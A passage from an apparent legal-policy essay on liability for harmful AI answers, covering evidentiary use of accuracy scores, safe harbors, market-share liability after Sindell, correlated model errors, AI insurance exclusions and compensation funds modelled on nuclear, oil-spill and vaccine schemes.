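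A high score is weaker evidence for the defense. A provider with 99% accuracy can show that it took care in general, but the claimant is suing over a wrong answer. Both sides also need a score that reflects ordinary use, and scores on exam questions often don't.

The main objection is that this punishes companies for being candid. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people, and argues that serving so many of them for profit increases the company's responsibility. Hilbert could not have made this calculation for a rival that had never looked for such signs. If lawyers regularly use published figures this way, companies will test less.

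The objection applies to what a provider learns on its own, such as from an internal test or a pattern in its users' complaints. It has little force against tests the register's office runs itself, because those results don't depend on the provider's candor.

A safe harbor could protect those findings, as American federal law already does for road safety data. States compile data on dangerous roads to qualify for federal money, and people who sue over a crash can't use that compilation as evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 2003 but read it narrowly, so records the police had collected for their own purposes stayed available. A register law could likewise stop claimants from using the voluntary part of a return to prove what a provider knew, while leaving the original test records open to disclosure. A provider would lose the protection if it lied, or if it found a serious danger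 and did nothing.

A safe harbor this narrow takes away few of an injured person's rights, but it also gives a company's lawyers only modest reassurance. A broader one would probably be unlawful in the EU for claims under the directive. National law can't limit a manufacturer's liability toward an injured person, and courts must be able to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

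Germany's new act goes further by letting courts order third parties, including market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman adds that third parties can refuse to reveal their own trade secrets or those of others outside the case. A German register office might therefore have to hand over a return, but could probably withhold the usage volumes of providers that aren't being sued.

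Missing records can also help a claimant. The directive's preamble calls for courts to presume a defect when a product lacks the logging that the law requires. The presumption applies only to safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, so a court might not apply it if a register law required logs only for calculating fees. A legislature that wants logs to help injured people should state that purpose in the law.

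### Dividing damages by market share

Market-share liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumor that she blamed on it. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. Under the ordinary rule, a claimant has to show which company's product caused the injury, so Sindell would have lost.

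The court had made an exception in 1948, when two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man and one of them hit him in the eye. It held each hunter liable for all the damages unless he could prove he hadn't caused the injury. That rule didn't fit Sindell's case, because the company responsible might not have been among the few she was suing.

The court voted four to three to adapt the rule. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the drug, each pays damages in proportion to its share of sales unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't make DES until after Sindell was born.

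The court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage. The equivalent for AI would be each provider's usage volume in one field during one period, which nobody yet collects.

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably did not cause the injury. He also warned that the few companies within reach of California's courts would pay the other companies' shares. The court addressed the second problem in 1988 by ruling that each company owes only its own share, even if the claimant recovers less than the full amount. Applying that rule requires a figure for the whole market, which a register can't provide if it leaves out some companies.

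#### Why logs usually make it unnecessary

Sindell sued a generation after her mother took the drug, and the makers had kept no list of patients. A chatbot user, by contrast, often still has the conversation. The company behind an app knows which provider it pays, and the provider has a record of the request, at least for a while. If a single log entry matches the conversation, the court can identify the provider and does not need to estimate responsibility from market shares.

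Providers may delete their logs within a few months, but an injured person may not see a lawyer for a year. A law could require providers and app makers to keep the time, account and model version of each request, but not its text, for several years. These records would identify the provider in most cases and would probably help injured people more than volume reports would.

Some cases would still lack a usable log. For example, an app might send each question to whichever of five models was cheapest and keep no record of the choice. Even then, an injured person in the EU could often claim from the app maker alone. Market shares would matter mainly when the app maker had no money, or when it later tried to recover its payment from the five providers.

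#### When error rates differ

Sindell's rule also assumes that all products are equally dangerous. That was reasonable for pills with the same formula, but models differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose firms A and B supply the whole market in one field, and a court has to divide $10 million in damages between them.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 70% | 30% |
| Error rate | 1% | 4% |
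| Wrong answers per million requests in the market | 7,000 | 12,000 |
| Share of wrong answers | 37% | 63% |
| Damages divided by market share | $7 million | $3 million |
| Damages divided by wrong answers | $3.7 million | $6.3 million |

Dividing by market share charges A 70% of the damages, although its model gave only about 37% of the wrong answers. It also gives B little reason to improve, because B would still owe $3 million if it halved its error rate. A fairer formula weights each firm's volume by its error rate:

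firm's share = (its volume × its error rate) ÷ (sum of volume × error rate for all firms)

Under this formula, B would cut its bill from $6.3 million to $4.6 million by halving its error rate. But small differences in measured accuracy can change the result substantially. If A's true error rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, its share would rise from 37% to 47%, and it would owe about $1 million more. The formula also treats every wrong answer as equally dangerous.

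Weighting by errors raises another problem. If a wrong answer must have come from A or B, there is a 63% chance that it came from B. The usual standard of proof in American civil cases is "more likely than not", so a claimant could argue that B should pay everything. Richardson accepted that market data can help show that a particular company probably caused an injury. Dividing the damages is fairer, because if courts relied on such figures alone, B would pay for every injury of this kind and A for none, although A's model caused more than a third of them.

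The EU directive probably rules out market-share liability in claims brought under it. The claimant must prove that the product's defect caused the damage, though a presumption sometimes helps, and member states can't adopt stricter or looser rules. A national court might still use market shares in a negligence case.

### Shared models and correlated errors

Bauer argues that as models improve, they share a larger fraction of their remaining mistakes. The main evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. Faulty answer keys, like those that *From Small to Large* found in medical tests, may explain some of that agreement, since two models marked wrong may both be right.

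Bauer is mainly interested in professional firms that use AI and promise to pay if the work turns out to be faulty. Suppose a law firm drafts a contract with AI and makes such a promise. The client can collect only by proving that the contract is faulty, and if the client's reviewer relies on the same model, it may miss the same mistake. Bauer's formula for the chance of proving a failure is:

chance of proof = p × (1 − s × c)

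Here p is the chance with an independent reviewer, c is the fraction of failures that come from shared errors, and s is the chance that the reviewer has the same blind spot. If p is 80%, c is 60% and s is 40%, the chance falls to about 61%. To compensate its clients fully on average, the firm would have to promise 1.64 times the loss, up from 1.25 times with an independent reviewer.

That promise can be more than the firm can afford to pay, or so large that a court treats it as a penalty and won't enforce it. On Bauer's reading, American courts enforce roughly the amount of the loss, so even the smaller promise would be too large in the United States.

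The argument is plausible, but its numbers are poorly supported. Nobody can observe s, and Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, assumed several of the other values. The argument also doesn't apply where a mechanical check can find the mistake, such as when software fails to compile.

Better logs wouldn't solve this problem, because the reviewer would misread them in the same way. Bauer therefore wants companies to disclose which models they use and to have each model's work checked by a model from a different provider. A register could show how likely an accidental overlap is. Bauer cites a survey in which the three largest providers had 40%, 27% and 21% of business spending on language models. If two firms picked providers at random in those proportions, there would be at least a 28% chance (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²) that they picked the same one.

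Disclosing the origin of models would also help injured people directly. Suppose ten apps from different companies each injure one person. If the apps turn out to run on versions of the same model, the ten people have a defendant in common and can compare evidence. The directive's preamble would let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. It isn't clear whether two fine-tuned versions of a model would count as one series, but nobody could raise the question without knowing where the versions came from. In its return, a provider could name the base model for each model it sells and any model whose outputs it used for training.

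### Funds and compulsory insurance

Winning a case is worth little if the defendant can't pay, and insurers have begun to exclude AI harms from their cover. Since January 1, 2026, standard wording has let American insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. By spring, according to Bauer, insurers including Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had filed to use this wording or their own version, and state regulators had approved most of the filings. Insurers still decide policy by policy whether to add the exclusion. Some sell separate AI cover, usually capped at about $10 million to $25 million per risk.

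The exclusions don't mention correlated errors, though such errors would give insurers a good reason to be careful. An insurer can cover 1,000 restaurants because they won't all burn down in the same week. If it covers 1,000 apps that run on one model, a single bad update could produce claims from all of them.

A government could instead require providers to pay into a fund. Hilbert suggests the American vaccine and nuclear schemes as models, and the tax that pays for oil spills is another.

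| Scheme | Who pays | Amount | When they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Owners of large reactors, equally per reactor | Up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge | After an accident that costs more than $500 million |
| Oil spills | Refineries and importers | 9 cents a barrel, under a tax due to expire at the end of 2025 | In advance |
| Vaccine injuries | Vaccine makers and importers | 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | In advance |

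#### How the three schemes work

The nuclear scheme dates from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year. If an accident at any site costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess through "retrospective premiums". Owners pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor until they have paid their share.

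With the surcharge, this provides about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that, which critics call a subsidy, since the Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. In return for this limit, owners give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. No accident covered by the scheme has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost about $71 million. The amount owed doesn't depend on volume, so a reactor that was shut down for half the year owes as much as one that ran every day.

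The company that spilled the oil normally pays first, up to a legal limit. The oil fund pays for cleanup and damage if nobody knows who spilled the oil, or if the company refuses to pay or has reached its limit. The fund then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The tax for the vaccine fund is 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed at $2.25. The fund pays people without requiring proof of fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine, and if one of them appears within a set time after the shot, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it. Hilbert reports that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding about the cause.

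#### What AI has in common with them

Providers can count requests about as easily as drug companies count doses, and a few large companies handle much of the traffic. Unlike a vaccine, however, an open model can be copied, so a clinic can download one and run it without being counted or paying into the fund.

Harm from AI is also harder to recognize. An oil slick is visible, and a doctor can check a patient's symptoms against the vaccine injury table, but a person who took the wrong dose after asking a chatbot has the same symptoms as anyone else who took that dose. An AI fund would need the saved conversation as proof, and would do better to start with a short list of injuries, such as poisonings from wrong dosing advice.

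A flat charge per request works poorly because requests differ so much in risk. Suppose a fund needs $500 million a year for injuries from health advice, and providers handle 5 trillion requests a year, of which 50 billion are about health. Charging every request equally would come to a hundredth of a cent each, but most of the money would come from uses unrelated to health, such as recipe apps. Charging only the health requests would come to one cent each, and providers would then have to report their volume by field.

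Retrospective premiums would suit rare disasters better than everyday mistakes. If an AI disaster caused $2 billion of damage and insurance paid $25 million, five providers sharing the rest equally would owe $395 million each. A register would only have to supply their names. But the scheme depends on the other members being able to pay, and the bill might bankrupt a lab that loses money every year. If the labs' models shared the flaw that caused the disaster, the labs might all face their own lawsuits at once. Providers would therefore have to set money aside in advance.

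A more immediate problem with compulsory insurance is that the market for separate AI policies couldn't supply $500 million of cover for each provider, the amount the law requires for each nuclear site. Injury records and usage volumes for each field would help insurers set prices, because they could calculate claims per million health requests, and this might persuade some insurers to offer more cover.

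In the EU, a compensation fund could add to ordinary liability but not replace it, because the directive doesn't allow national caps on what a manufacturer owes. It does let member states set up funds, preferably without public money, for people who can't get compensation because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Germany's parliament has made a non-binding request that its government consider a privately funded one for defective products in general. Such a fund could cover AI and charge providers according to their reported volume in the riskiest fields.
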